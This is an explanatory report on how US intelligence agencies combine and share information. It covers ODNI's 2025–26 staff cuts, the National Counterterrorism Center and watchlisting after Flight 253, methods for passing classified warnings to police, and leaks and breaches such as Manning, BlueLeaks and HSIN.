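Blair should have been in a fairly strong position. The CIA does not belong to any department, so Panetta had no cabinet secretary for section 1018 to protect, and the law required him to report to the Director. But Panetta had a large agency, close ties to the White House and an existing practice that suited him, so he only needed that practice to continue while the two sides argued. If a Director could lose to the CIA under these conditions, an order that the Pentagon opposed would have had even less chance.

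### Better integration or another layer

Supporters of the office argue that someone has to oversee the whole intelligence community, and that before 2005 the person with that duty was busy running the CIA. The Director's staff took over the president's daily intelligence briefing from the CIA and opened it to analysts from other agencies. The office also houses the National Intelligence Council, whose assessments are supposed to record where the agencies disagree. A president briefed only by the CIA may not learn that State Department analysts read the same evidence differently.

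Critics see ODNI as an extra layer of management. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants to limit it to 650 full-time staff and send most of the rest back to their own agencies, where he said they could do "real intelligence work" instead of "bureaucratic make-work" (quoted in Suciu, 2026). John Sipher, a former CIA station chief in Moscow, would abolish the office. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it suffered from political interference as well as bloat (*New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged*, 2026).

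Critics often point to ODNI's growth, but without the NCTC the office was much closer to the size the 9/11 Commission proposed. The Commission proposed a staff of several hundred, and ODNI had about 2,000 people by January 2025. However, the Commission's figure was for the Director's management staff and did not include the NCTC, ODNI's largest component, which had more than 1,000 people at its height, according to former officials.

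Neither the office's supporters nor its critics have much public evidence about its results. Nobody has published a measure of how quickly reports move between agencies now compared with 2004, and much of the office's work is secret. Supporters can show that the office does work no single agency was set up to do, but they have not shown that this work needed 2,000 people. Critics have not shown which parts of it the agencies would continue on their own.

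### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Tulsi Gabbard, who became Director in February 2025, sided with the office's critics. On 20 August she announced a plan called ODNI 2.0, which ODNI (2025) said would shrink the office by more than 40% by the end of September and save over $700 million a year. She said the office had become "bloated and inefficient", and accused the intelligence community of leaking secrets and using intelligence as a political weapon. Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* (2025) put the total cut lower, at about 35%, with about 1,500 people still at the office that August and another 200 due to leave.

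ODNI's main argument for the plan was that its centers for biosecurity, cyber threats and foreign influence were redundant because other parts of the office, chiefly the National Intelligence Council, already followed those subjects. Scaling down the three centers and closing the National Intelligence University would save about $86 million a year, roughly an eighth of the promised total. The argument depended on the council being able to cover those subjects, but Gabbard had dismissed its chair and vice chair that May, after it produced an assessment that contradicted President Trump's claims about Venezuela's ties to a criminal gang.

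The second wave came when Gabbard left in June 2026. On 19 June, Trump installed Bill Pulte, a mortgage regulator with no background in intelligence, as acting director. The law requires nominees for Director to have extensive national security expertise, but Pulte was not a nominee. 6abc's *Trump's acting director of national intelligence begins firings at agency, sources say* reports that Trump told the Wall Street Journal an acting director was "less shackled".

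CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026) reported that within days Pulte had fired six people and sent 45 back to their home agencies. A source told the network that they had no tasks, or outdated ones. That week the office also put on leave Will Ruger, the deputy director for mission integration, the part of ODNI most directly concerned with getting agencies to work together. A third round of cuts followed on 10 July.

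On 28 July, hours before the Senate voted on his replacement, Pulte announced a fifth and "near final" round of staff cuts. In a post quoted by The Daily Wire, he described it as "an approximately 30% Staff Reduction from Weeks Ago" but did not give the number of people. "From Weeks Ago" suggests that the 30% included his earlier rounds. If he was counting from the roughly 1,300 people there in mid-June, about 900 would have remained, which fits later reports of fewer than 1,000. But the newsletter *Estimating the estimators* noted that the New York Times doubted how far the last cuts had gone.

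Trump's reasons were that the office had been too big for too long and that it included people from the Obama and Biden administrations who should not be there. Republicans in Congress argued that lawmakers had always meant it to be lean, according to The Record's *Senate confirms Clayton as intel chief after delays* (2026). Critics objected partly to the method. Sipher, who wants the office gone, said "this isn't the way to do it". Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who had worked in Trump's White House, called the removals "performative firing". Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, wrote to Pulte on 22 June to warn him against using a temporary post to make lasting staff changes.

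Democrats also cited Pulte's appointment when they helped to block the renewal of Section 702, the law that lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The law lapsed in June. Defense One's *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump’s next intelligence director* (2026) reported that communications companies were still complying with requests in July. Himes worried that any of them could now challenge a request.

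The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton by 51 votes to 47, and he took office on 3 August. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that by late October he had fired several officials, removed a team that Gabbard had set up to declassify old files, and said he wanted to restore the office's "traditional" work of coordinating the agencies. In early November, Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026) relayed news that he was trying to rehire detailees. Later that month he took temporary charge of the White House cyber office in addition to his AI duties.

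### An office on loan

ODNI relies heavily on detailees, who are staff on loan from other agencies. This is a sensible way to staff a coordinator, because detailees know what their own agencies hold and whom to ask for it, and they take what they learn back with them. But it also makes the office easy to empty, because a detailee who returns to their agency still has a job and nobody has to justify a dismissal. Of the first 51 people Pulte removed, 45 were detailees who returned to their agencies, and Cotton could tell the Senate that no "mass firings" were taking place.

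Refilling the office is slower, even though the people who left are still on the government's payroll. Their agencies have given them other work, and some may not want to return to an office that sent them away at a few days' notice. If an agency refuses to release someone, the Director can use the formal transfer power, which has a two-year limit and requires the budget office's approval.

Being named in law gives a center limited protection. The U.S. Code lists the counterproliferation center, the forerunner of the biosecurity center, among the bodies that the Director must oversee, but Gabbard still scaled it down. Permanent employees were not safe either, since she cut hundreds of posts before Pulte arrived. But a new warning center that borrowed nearly all its experts would be especially vulnerable, because a Director could stop most of its work in a week without closing it. Congress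 could make that harder by giving the center a core of permanent staff and fixing the length of each loan, so that ending one early required a stated reason. The Director would then have less freedom to send back people who were not needed, and Pulte's defenders said that was all he had done.

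## How the National Counterterrorism Center combines intelligence

The NCTC is slightly older than ODNI, the office that houses it. In January 2003 President Bush announced its predecessor, the Terrorist Threat Integration Center, to bring together the government's information on terrorist threats. It opened that May with staff on loan from the CIA, the FBI and several departments. Its director, John Brennan, was a CIA officer who reported to the head of the CIA and could not give orders to the other agencies that supplied his staff and his reports. Congress had given much the same work to the Department of Homeland Security a few months earlier, so it was unclear which of the two was responsible.

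The 9/11 Commission proposed building its new center on the existing Terrorist Threat Integration Center, led by John Brennan. President Bush created the National Counterterrorism Center by executive order in August 2004, four months before Congress established it in law.

### What the law lets the center do

The statute, reproduced in Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014), makes the NCTC the government's "primary organization" for analysing and integrating intelligence on terrorism, but the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security kept their own terrorism analysts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC)* (2018), the center must make sure that agencies get the intelligence they need to carry out their own plans or do independent analysis. A second group of analysts may catch what the first missed, but each group may also assume that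 the other is looking into a threat.

The center also does "strategic operational planning", which means working out which agency should do what against a terrorist group. A plan might have the Treasury freeze a group's money while diplomats press a foreign government to arrest its leaders. But the NCTC has no authority to direct the resulting operations, and Treasury officials and diplomats still take orders from their own departments. This division, which the 9/11 Commission had proposed, probably made the center easier for the Pentagon and the CIA to accept.

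The center's director has two superiors because the center both analyzes intelligence and plans operations. Under the U.S. Code, the president appoints the director, the Senate confirms the appointment, and the director may hold no other post in the executive branch. The director reports to the Director of National Intelligence on the center's budget, its analysis and other agencies' intelligence operations, but directly to the president on the planning and progress of other joint operations. Many of those operations involve departments that the Director of National Intelligence does not oversee.

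Congress left intelligence that concerns only domestic terrorists out of the center's main mission. The mission covers an American inspired by the Islamic State, for example, but not one who attacks a government building over a tax dispute. The FBI leads on purely domestic cases, and after the bureau's spying scandals of the 1970s there were good reasons to keep an office that handles foreign intelligence away from Americans' politics. The NCTC may still receive domestic information it needs for its work.

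Some cases are hard to place on either side of that line. In 2026 two teenagers attacked the Islamic Center of San Diego. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Failure to Protect* (2026), a report highly critical of the Trump administration, they had referred to the man who attacked a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. The attackers were in California but took their model from abroad.

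### From a field report to an airport

A CIA officer abroad might hear that a student has visited a terrorist training camp, and learn the student's name and date of birth. The officer's report can then take two routes through the NCTC. Flight 253 showed how much can go wrong when the people handling one route do not know what those handling the other have found.

One route leads to the center's analysts, many of whom are on loan from other agencies. ODNI's *National Counterterrorism Center* page says that the center is authorized to access all terrorism-related information the government holds. An analyst from the FBI might sit at a desk with several computers, each connected to a different agency's network, and search CIA cables as well as FBI case files. The center has said that it brings together more than 30 such networks. The analyst looks for other reports about the student, the camp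 or the people who run it, and may write an assessment that goes to other agencies or the White House. But analysts can't always pass on the reports they read, because the agency that wrote a report can restrict its further distribution.

The CIA also sends the student's details to the NCTC as a nomination for the watchlist, and staff there create a record in the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE), the government's central classified database of known and suspected international terrorists. TIDE replaced TIPOFF, the State Department list that the CIA had failed to use for Mihdhar. TIDE records can include the secret reporting behind a suspicion, so airline staff and most police officers cannot see them.

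If the record meets a further standard, the NCTC sends the person's name and other identifying details, but not the classified intelligence, to the FBI-run Terrorist Screening Center. The usual standard is "reasonable suspicion" that the person is involved in terrorism, which is more than a hunch but less than an arrest requires. Bush created the Screening Center in 2003 to merge a dozen separate watchlists. The FBI nominates purely domestic suspects to it without going through TIDE.

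The Screening Center then supplies different parts of its watchlist to different users. Visa officers check applicants against it, border officers check arriving travellers, and police may see an alert during a traffic stop. Two smaller lists matter most for flying. People on the Selectee List get extra screening at the airport, and people on the No Fly List cannot board. Both lists have stricter standards than the watchlist as a whole, so the government may let someone fly even if it suspects him of terrorism.

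A person correctly placed on a watchlist can still board a plane if the airline checks the list too late. On 3 May 2010 the government put Faisal Shahzad, who had tried to bomb Times Square two days earlier, on the No Fly List. He boarded a flight to Dubai that evening because the airline had not yet checked the updated list. Border officers found his name on the final passenger list and had the plane held. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security, then cut the time airlines had to check urgent updates from 24 hours to two, and by the end of that year it had taken over checking passengers against the list.

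### Flight 253

On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to detonate explosives hidden in his underwear as Northwest Airlines Flight 253 from Amsterdam descended towards Detroit. The device caught fire but did not explode, and passengers and crew overpowered him. Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, the network's branch in Yemen, had trained and equipped him. Dianne Feinstein and Kit Bond, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in a committee statement that the attack failed only because the bomb did not explode.

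The government had received an unusually good warning. In November Abdulmutallab's father, a prominent banker, went to the US embassy in Abuja, Nigeria, and said he feared his son had become involved with extremists in Yemen. Embassy officers reported this to Washington and recommended putting the son on the No Fly List. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) says that officials at CIA headquarters and the NCTC's watchlisting office decided there was enough information against him to justify a record in TIDE but not to put him on any watchlist.

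The State Department also failed to find Abdulmutallab's existing US visa when it checked, because someone had misspelled his name. The committee thought that a search allowing for variant spellings, or one using his passport number, would probably have found it. The department could then have revoked the visa on its own authority, but it usually waited for the intelligence agencies to decide whether someone belonged on a watchlist. The NCTC's watchlisting office usually processed the information it received without looking for more.

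The New York Times reported in January 2010 that the United States had also intercepted communications in which al-Qaeda members in Yemen said that a man called "Umar Farouk" had volunteered for an operation. Later intercepts mentioned 25 December and ways of moving people to the West. Abdulmutallab's father had already supplied his son's full name, a family history and a link to Yemen, and the intercepts contained part of the name and signs of a plot. Together, this information would have made a strong case for stopping Abdulmutallab from flying, but no analyst combined it.

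The Senate committee identified fourteen points of failure. They are easier to compare when grouped by the steps of a warning.

| Step | What went wrong, with the committee's numbering |
|---|---|
| Collection | The NSA did not pursue chances to collect more (11) |
| Sharing | The CIA did not send reports to all the right offices inside the agency (3) and sent out key reporting only after the attack (5); a misconfigured account kept an FBI analyst from reports in the bureau's own systems (8); the NSA did not nominate a person it had only partly identified (13) |
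| Combination | One CIA office did not search databases that held relevant reports (4); another searched too narrowly (6); CIA counterterrorism analysts (7) and NCTC analysts (9) did not connect what they had; the NCTC's watchlisting office did no further research (10); analysts did not connect reports that partly identified him, or make sure others received them (12) |
| Judgement | Officials read the watchlisting standard too rigidly (2); analysts concentrated on threats to American interests in Yemen (14) |
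| Action | The State Department did not revoke his visa (1) |

The table lists no delivery failure because nobody had produced a warning to deliver. Border officers did notice the father's report when they checked the passenger list after the flight had left, and they planned to question Abdulmutallab when he landed.

### Who was supposed to connect the reports

Dennis Blair, then Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that the failure differed from that of 2001 because the agencies had collected and shared the intelligence but failed "to connect, integrate, and understand" it. The White House review similarly found that counterterrorism agencies had failed to "identify, correlate, and fuse" what the government already held.

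Two Republicans on the Senate committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, disagreed with Blair. They had served on the congressional inquiry into the 2001 attacks and recognized some of the same problems, such as poor search tools and scattered databases. Several of the committee's fourteen points also concern sharing. Officers outside the CIA and the NCTC might have made the connection if the CIA had sent out its key report promptly. The committee asked the CIA to circulate such reports within two days and to ensure that temporary staff assignments did not delay them.

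But Chambliss and Burr also wrote that the CIA and the NCTC had access to all the relevant reports. So Blair was right about the two organizations with the best chance of stopping Abdulmutallab, even though sharing was poor elsewhere. Wider access might have given someone else a chance to notice him, but it would not have given the NCTC any more relevant reports.

The center's own account of its job is harder to defend. The NCTC replied in writing to the Senate Intelligence Committee that "no one entity" in the intelligence community had sole responsibility for connecting related intelligence, or for failing to. It told committee staff that it concentrated on broad assessments and support for senior policymakers. Its daily report, *Threats and Threads*, covered only the most serious threats, and no single office in the center examined the rest. Chambliss and Burr pointed out that a threat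 is no longer low priority if it succeeds.

The NCTC had a partial defense. Intelligence officials told the committee that the reports on Abdulmutallab were among thousands, and that other threats looked more pressing at the time. The center's computers could not follow every lead, so its analysts had to search several databases separately and rely on memory to link what they found. The committee acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight.

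By 2009 the government had a database for this work and a statute giving the center the main responsibility for it, but the center's managers had not assigned anyone to do it for threats of this kind. It was therefore no particular person's job to check whether the banker's son in Nigeria was the "Umar Farouk" in Yemen. Chambliss and Burr accepted that overlapping work by several agencies is a useful check, but they wanted one agency to have ultimate responsibility. Their argument resembles the 9/11 Commission's finding that nobody was in charge of the Mihdhar case.

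### Pursuit teams, lower thresholds and longer retention

The NCTC soon created teams of analysts, known as the Pursuit Group, to follow leads that nobody else was following. According to the Daily Herald, the Director of National Intelligence's office said in May 2010 that their job was to pursue threat threads "thoroughly and exhaustively" and to identify what other agencies should do next. This change addressed what had gone wrong more directly than any other. A pursuit analyst starts with an incomplete lead, such as a first name or a phone number, and keeps looking for the person behind it. The center still could not order the FBI or the CIA to act on the results.

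The government also made it easier to put people on the watchlist. The Washington Post reported in December 2010 that one credible tip could be enough, which would have helped in Abdulmutallab's case. The Senate committee had asked for more flexibility, including extra weight for the views of experienced officers in the field. It also wanted TIDE to accept records of people agencies had only partly identified. These records are useful if a later report supplies the missing details, but until then they can match the wrong people.

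The third change concerned data that the NCTC copies from other agencies, such as travel and immigration records. These databases mostly describe people with no connection to terrorism. Under its earlier rules, the center had to remove information on Americans within 180 days unless it found such a connection. In March 2012 the attorney general, Eric Holder, approved guidelines that let the center keep the data for up to five years. The argument was that a record may look harmless until a new report arrives. Mary Ellen Callahan, the chief privacy officer at the Department of Homeland Security, objected internally that the change would alter how the government treats ordinary citizens.

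Reviewers disagreed about whether to widen access to counterterrorism information. Blair had asked John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, to lead a panel on Flight 253 and on the shooting at Fort Hood, Texas, in which an army psychiatrist killed 13 people in November 2009. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting* says the panel found several missed opportunities that could have improved the odds of detecting either man. But the panel opposed the Senate committee's recommendation to give more people access to certain counterterrorism information. The committee stood by its recommendation.

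### A larger database

TIDE had about 540,000 names in 2008 and about 875,000 by the spring of 2013, according to Reuters. By early 2017 the NCTC put the total at about 1.6 million people, of whom roughly 16,000 were US citizens or permanent residents. The No Fly List grew much faster, from fewer than 4,000 people before the Flight 253 attack to about 47,000 by August 2013, according to government documents that The Intercept published.

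Adding names makes it less likely that the next Abdulmutallab is missing from the list. But it also makes being listed weaker evidence that a person is dangerous, and gives officials more records to keep accurate. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, ended up on the No Fly List in 2004 because an FBI agent ticked the wrong boxes on a form. She needed years of litigation and a trial to get the government to admit the mistake.

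Listing a suspect in TIDE may do little to prevent an attack, as the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 showed. Two brothers, Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, killed three people and injured more than 260. Russia's security service had warned the FBI about Tamerlan, the elder brother, in March 2011, saying that he had turned to radical Islam and planned to join armed groups in Russia. An FBI agent interviewed him, found no link to terrorism, and closed the inquiry that June. In September the Russians gave the CIA a similar warning. The CIA nominated him for TIDE in October, and the NCTC added him.

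A 2014 review by four inspectors general found that Tamerlan Tsarnaev's watchlist entry had a variant spelling of his surname and the wrong dates of birth, so it did not match his travel documents when he flew to Russia in January 2012. A separate border alert, which the FBI had requested during its inquiry, did flag the trip, but the FBI did not reopen the case. He returned six months later.

Tsarnaev's name was misspelled, as Abdulmutallab's had been, but a perfect match would probably have led only to some questions at an airport. Watchlists work best against people who must cross a border to do harm, and Tsarnaev lived legally in Massachusetts and attacked a race a few miles from his home. Stopping him would have required someone to look at him again after the inquiry closed, but he was one of hundreds of thousands of people on the list, and being listed gave no one a particular reason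 to do so.

### Does the center work?

These cases show some evidence of improvement. The government took more than nineteen months to put Mihdhar on a watchlist. Abdulmutallab was in the central database within weeks of his father's visit, and Tsarnaev within about a month of the Russians' warning to the CIA. By 2009, the government was adding suspects' names to the shared database much faster than before 9/11, but it had improved less at connecting those names to other intelligence.

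Supporters can also point out that no foreign group has carried out anything like the 2001 attacks in the United States since then. People who already lived in the country carried out most of the deadliest jihadist attacks there after 2001. But over the same period, the United States also killed many of al-Qaeda's leaders, hardened cockpit doors, tightened its visa rules and greatly expanded its surveillance. Luck helped too, since Abdulmutallab's and Shahzad's bombs both failed. No public evidence shows how much of the result was due to the NCTC.

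The available cases also overrepresent failures, which lead to public inquiries, while successes may stay secret to protect sources. If the center's warning persuades a foreign government to arrest a plotter early, even government officials may be unable to tell whether he would have carried out the plot. The NCTC's critics therefore have better-documented examples than its defenders, but this does not show that failures are more common.

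The government could publish some measures of the center's performance without exposing sources, such as how long an average nomination takes, what share of attackers were already in TIDE, and how often agencies follow up the center's leads. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that no single body was routinely assessing the overall effects of the watchlisting changes made after Flight 253. Agencies knew they were adding more people, but nobody was responsible for finding out whether this justified the burden on travellers and on the officials who had to process the additions.

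### The center in late 2026

The NCTC, which has the main responsibility for assessing terrorist threats, has spent most of 2026 without a Senate-confirmed director. Joe Kent resigned on 17 March over the US-Israeli war on Iran, publicly disagreeing with the president about a leading state sponsor of terrorism. He wrote that he "cannot in good conscience" support the war. *Joe Kent, top counterterrorism official, says Iran posed no imminent threat* (Kim, 2026) reports that he objected to the administration's justification for the strikes.

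Kent had faced accusations of political interference himself. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee report says that, before he became the center's director, he was responsible for efforts to change the assessment of Venezuela that contradicted the president.

His deputy, Joseph Weirsky, became acting director. Weirsky served 26 years in the Marine Corps and retired in 2020 as a master gunnery sergeant, according to ODNI's *Acting Director NCTC* page. The White House sent his nomination for the permanent post to the Senate on 10 November. Legis1's *Counterterrorism Chief Nominee To Be Vetted In Senate Hearing* (2026) reported that his hearing would be on 18 November.

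The center's mission now also includes drug cartels and gangs, which the Trump administration has designated as foreign terrorist organizations. According to ODNI's *Press Releases* page, NCTC intelligence led to the December 2025 arrest in Mexico of a man wanted for the murder of a 16-year-old in Texas. He belonged to a criminal family that trafficked drugs and people for a cartel. The administration's counterterrorism strategy of May 2026 focuses on cartels and gangs, Islamist groups and "violent left-wing extremists".

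There is a reasonable case for the work on cartels, because they operate on both sides of the border and an office that can search foreign and domestic records together is well suited to tracking them. But the same analysts now have more groups to follow. *Failure to Protect* argues that the cartel designations have stretched the government's counterterrorism staff, and that the new strategy ignores white supremacists and barely discusses how terrorists use emerging technologies.

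The wider mission also brings the NCTC closer to ordinary police files. *Failure to Protect* cites a February 2026 ProPublica report that the center was trying to take over a Justice Department database built for organized crime and drug cases. The database includes witnesses and other people who are not suspected of a crime. Leaders of the task forces that now run it told congressional staff in July that they still controlled it and had kept limits on access.

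The center's current staff size is uncertain. In September 2025, a former senior official told Defense One (2025) that it faced severe cuts. In July 2026, officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it had largely escaped that summer's cuts, but they spoke before Pulte announced his last round. Public reports do not specify how many of the detailees Clayton wants back, if any, worked on counterterrorism.

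## Moving secrets to people who can use them, and what leaks cost

An NCTC analyst can search CIA cables and FBI case files, but the person best placed to stop an attack may be a transit police officer or a stadium's head of security, and few of them hold a security clearance. If the evidence comes from a tapped phone, telling them about the tap risks losing the source, because the plotters may find out and stop using the phone. But they can't prepare if they're told nothing.

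Intelligence agencies have several ways around this problem, but each has weaknesses. Suppose the NSA intercepts a call in which members of a terrorist group abroad discuss driving truck bombs into Chicago's train stations on a particular weekend.

### Ways around the clearance barrier

The NSA could put a tear line in its report. Officials may release the text below that line at a lower classification. The name comes from paper reports, whose lower part a reader could tear off and pass on. The text above the line would identify the phone and the speakers, while the text below might mention only that a terrorist group has shown interest in attacking passenger railways with vehicles. Chicago's police could read the lower part but could not tell whether it came from an intercept or a rumour, so they would have little basis for paying officers overtime to guard the stations.

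The author could instead write for release from the start, as the 9/11 Commission recommended, so that other offices don't have to ask for a releasable version later. But some facts reveal their source. If only four people knew which weekend the group had chosen, and the group sees a report that gives the date, it will know that one of them talked or that someone was listening. A careful author therefore leaves out the date, even though it is the detail the police need most.

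Sanitised bulletins combine several reports and leave out the sources. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security write Joint Intelligence Bulletins for police, sometimes with the NCTC. In *Action Needed to Further Develop the Information Sharing Environment* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 130 of them on the FBI's law enforcement portal in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. Over the same period, the FBI also shared 10,718 shorter reports from its field offices through the portal, nearly six a day. Some fusion center officials told GAO that they often got the same product from several federal mailing lists, but preferred duplicates to having information withheld. In 2007 Congress arranged for state and local officers to work at the NCTC, where they could tell federal analysts what a police department would do with a draft bulletin. These officers could improve the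 wording but could not release details the NSA wanted to protect.

Giving local officials clearances avoids much of this rewriting. A police commander with a Secret clearance might learn that the warning came from an intercept and that the speakers named Chicago. But the background check can take months, and the commander needs a secure room and an approved computer to read the report. The commander can't tell uncleared officers why they have been posted to a railway platform. Officials from all six fusion centers GAO interviewed said their analysts' access to clearances had improved since 2017, though two centers still had trouble getting analysts into parts of an FBI system. Staff at AI companies also need clearances and approved systems to read classified warnings.

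When there is no time for a background check, officials can give someone temporary access for a single briefing. Federal officials did this in February 2018 to brief election officials from all 50 states on foreign threats to voting. This works well when one person can make a decision on the spot. But the person usually leaves without notes and can't discuss the briefing with staff, and the information may be out of date within a week.

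Originator control (ORCON) requires readers to ask the agency that wrote a report before passing it on. If the NSA applied ORCON to the Chicago report, an FBI analyst could read it but would need the NSA's permission to tell the police. This protects sources and reassures foreign services that the US will not share their secrets more widely than they agreed. It also delays the warning until someone at the NSA answers. In *Information Sharing*, the WMD Commission wanted the Director of National Intelligence, or someone the Director chose, to control access instead.

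The same panel thought that a strict "need to know" rule could not work on a computer network. It proposed opening most reports to everyone with the right clearance and auditing who read what. Especially sensitive reports would go only to named readers or to groups defined by their work. Other analysts could search a catalogue to learn that a restricted report existed and whom to ask for it. The panel admitted that some reports are so sensitive that even a catalogue summary would reveal too much.

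### The Information Sharing Environment

Auditing and role-based access work across agencies only if the agencies describe records and users in the same way in their computer systems. One purpose of the Information Sharing Environment, which Congress ordered in 2004, was to make these descriptions consistent. It relied on rules and standards rather than a single database, and these had to work for states, cities, tribes and companies as well as federal agencies.

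Congress put a program manager in charge of the Information Sharing Environment, to issue standards, help settle disputes between agencies and report on their progress. The WMD Commission warned in 2005 that the role was "at bottom, only advisory", since the program manager had no control over budgets. The commission also objected that the scheme covered only terrorism. Analysts need to search all kinds of intelligence, because a report's connection to terrorism may not be obvious when someone writes it.

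President Bush appointed Ambassador Thomas McNamara as program manager in March 2006 and put his office under the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Center for Public Integrity. McNamara issued a plan, but in 2008 GAO was still asking for a clearer definition of its scope and for ways to measure results.

The office made the most progress on common formats and rules. It issued a standard for suspicious activity reports so that reports from different cities would have the same fields. It also supported a government-wide effort to replace more than 100 labels for sensitive but unclassified documents. Those labels had left officials unsure what they could share.

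In 2013 federal officials listed 16 objectives for completing the environment, and by 2017 agencies had finished 13. That count overstates their progress, because the remaining three were central to the original idea. The first was data tagging, or attaching labels that computers can use to find a record and decide who may open it. The second was a common way of verifying users, so that one agency's system could recognize another agency's staff. The third was a set of shared rules for deciding automatically who may find and retrieve a record. Without all three, an analyst could not search all the agencies at once and see exactly what their rules allowed.

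The program manager resigned in 2017 and the president did not name a successor. ODNI divided the office's duties among its other offices. Agencies carried out pilot projects related to the three unfinished objectives, but when GAO asked how much work remained, nobody had checked. Justice Department officials said checking was ODNI's responsibility, and an official from an ODNI office that worked on the projects said it had not checked.

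Congress then made the post harder to fill. In 2019 it made the Director of National Intelligence responsible for appointing the president's choice of program manager. In 2020 it barred the president from delegating responsibility for the Information Sharing Environment to the Director, but still required the Director to make the appointment. White House officials told GAO that this conflict had complicated their efforts to fill the post. GAO finished its audit in November 2022 but could not publish it until June 2023, because the Director's office spent months reviewing it for sensitive information.

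Information sharing continued after the loss of the program manager. Officials from five of the six fusion centers told GAO that sharing had improved since 2017. They valued having federal staff in or near their centers because they could get to know those staff personally. The sample is small and the officials depend on federal support, but their accounts suggest that local relationships kept working without a coordinator in Washington. The coordinator had mattered more for settling disputes between agencies and finishing the standards.

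### On and off the high-risk list

In January 2005, GAO added terrorism information sharing to its list of federal activities it considers especially vulnerable to failure. According to *Establishing Effective Mechanisms for Sharing and Managing Terrorism-Related Information*, it did so because the government had serious difficulty analysing key information and getting it to its partners in a timely, accurate and useful form.

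In February 2017 GAO removed terrorism-related information sharing from its High-Risk List, the only one of 32 areas to leave the list in that update (*Progress on Many High-Risk Areas, While Substantial Efforts Needed on Others*, 2017). GAO's *Terrorism-Related Information Sharing* page lists nine actions that justified the removal. For example, officials had updated their vision for the information-sharing environment, worked out its costs, shown that its leaders had enough authority, and begun tracking milestones. They also had to show that they could measure how much sharing had improved, or at least that they were "more fully developing" ways to do so.

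These are mostly signs of a well-managed programme. They do not show that police received better warnings, and GAO wrote that some risk remained. When GAO removed the area from the list, it also gave credit for leadership that lasted only until the program manager left in 2017. In its 2023 audit, GAO recommended that the White House fill the post and assess the unfinished work, but it did not say that the area should return to the list.

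### The 2010 cables

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 State Department cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. She gave the cables to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents, which began releasing them in bulk in November 2010.

The State Department had put the cables on SIPRNet, a military network for information classified up to Secret, so that more of the government could read them. Several hundred thousand people could use the network. Manning, an analyst in Iraq, was authorized to use it, and no control stopped her from reading cables about Iceland or downloading cables by the thousand. She copied files onto rewritable CDs. Five years earlier, the WMD Commission had suggested using terminals that could not write to a CD. The government learned what she had done from an online acquaintance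 she had confided in, not from an audit.

The leak made diplomacy harder. The US ambassador to Mexico resigned after his criticisms of the Mexican security forces became public, and Ecuador expelled the US ambassador over a cable about police corruption. The leak also reduced sharing inside the government, because the State Department disconnected its cable database from SIPRNet. Thousands of officials who had done nothing wrong lost access to cables they might have used.

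In October 2011 President Obama ordered each agency that ran classified networks to put a senior official in charge of sharing and protecting information, and to set up a programme to detect insiders who misused their access. He also created an interagency task force on insider threats. By then the Pentagon had disabled copying to removable media on most SIPRNet computers. These controls addressed how Manning had taken the files, but they could not remove the risk from people who needed wide access to do their jobs. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered NSA computer systems, copied many of the agency's documents and gave them to journalists.

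### BlueLeaks and the Homeland Security network

In June 2020 a group called Distributed Denial of Secrets published BlueLeaks, about 269 gigabytes of police files. The collection held more than a million files, some more than twenty years old, from over 200 police departments, fusion centers and related bodies. The files included bulletins and reports as well as names, phone numbers and some bank details.

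An outsider could get the files through Netsential, a Houston web company that many of the centers used. According to an alert from the fusion centers' national association, an intruder got in through one customer's account and used the site's upload feature to plant malicious code, which gave access to other customers' data. A center that tightly controlled who could read its files could still have lost them because another customer's account was insecure.

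The Homeland Security Information Network (HSIN), which carries sensitive but unclassified information among federal agencies, local police, companies and foreign partners, has been both accidentally exposed and deliberately breached. In March 2023, a contractor unfamiliar with the system was trying to fix a warning message and made a restricted intelligence section readable by every HSIN user. The error lasted until May. *Mitigation Measure for Preliminary Inquiry No. 2023-03* (Wainstein, 2024), by the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence chief, reviews an internal inquiry that found users without permission had opened 439 intelligence products a total of 1,525 times.

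Investigators could work out from the records roughly who had viewed the products. Private-sector users made 518 of the views and people who were not US citizens made 46, mostly of cybersecurity products. Many of the government users could have applied for access anyway, and none of the unauthorized users could download the files. But one product contained a police officer's home address and details about his family. The department's privacy office had judged the incident minor and, as far as the inquiry could tell, had not looked at any of the products.

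The breach in 2026 was more serious, and investigators know less about it. Automated systems and analysts flagged suspicious activity from 15 May, but staff twice dismissed it as a false alarm before declaring a breach on 4 June, according to TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'* (2026). The intruders altered server files, installed backdoors, stole files containing login credentials and deleted logs. By mid-July investigators had not identified them or established whether they had copied any intelligence. The department called HSIN a "legacy" system and said it had no sign that the intruders had reached classified networks. The department had announced in April 2022 that it would replace HSIN, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog says counterterrorism information sharing system needs program manager*.

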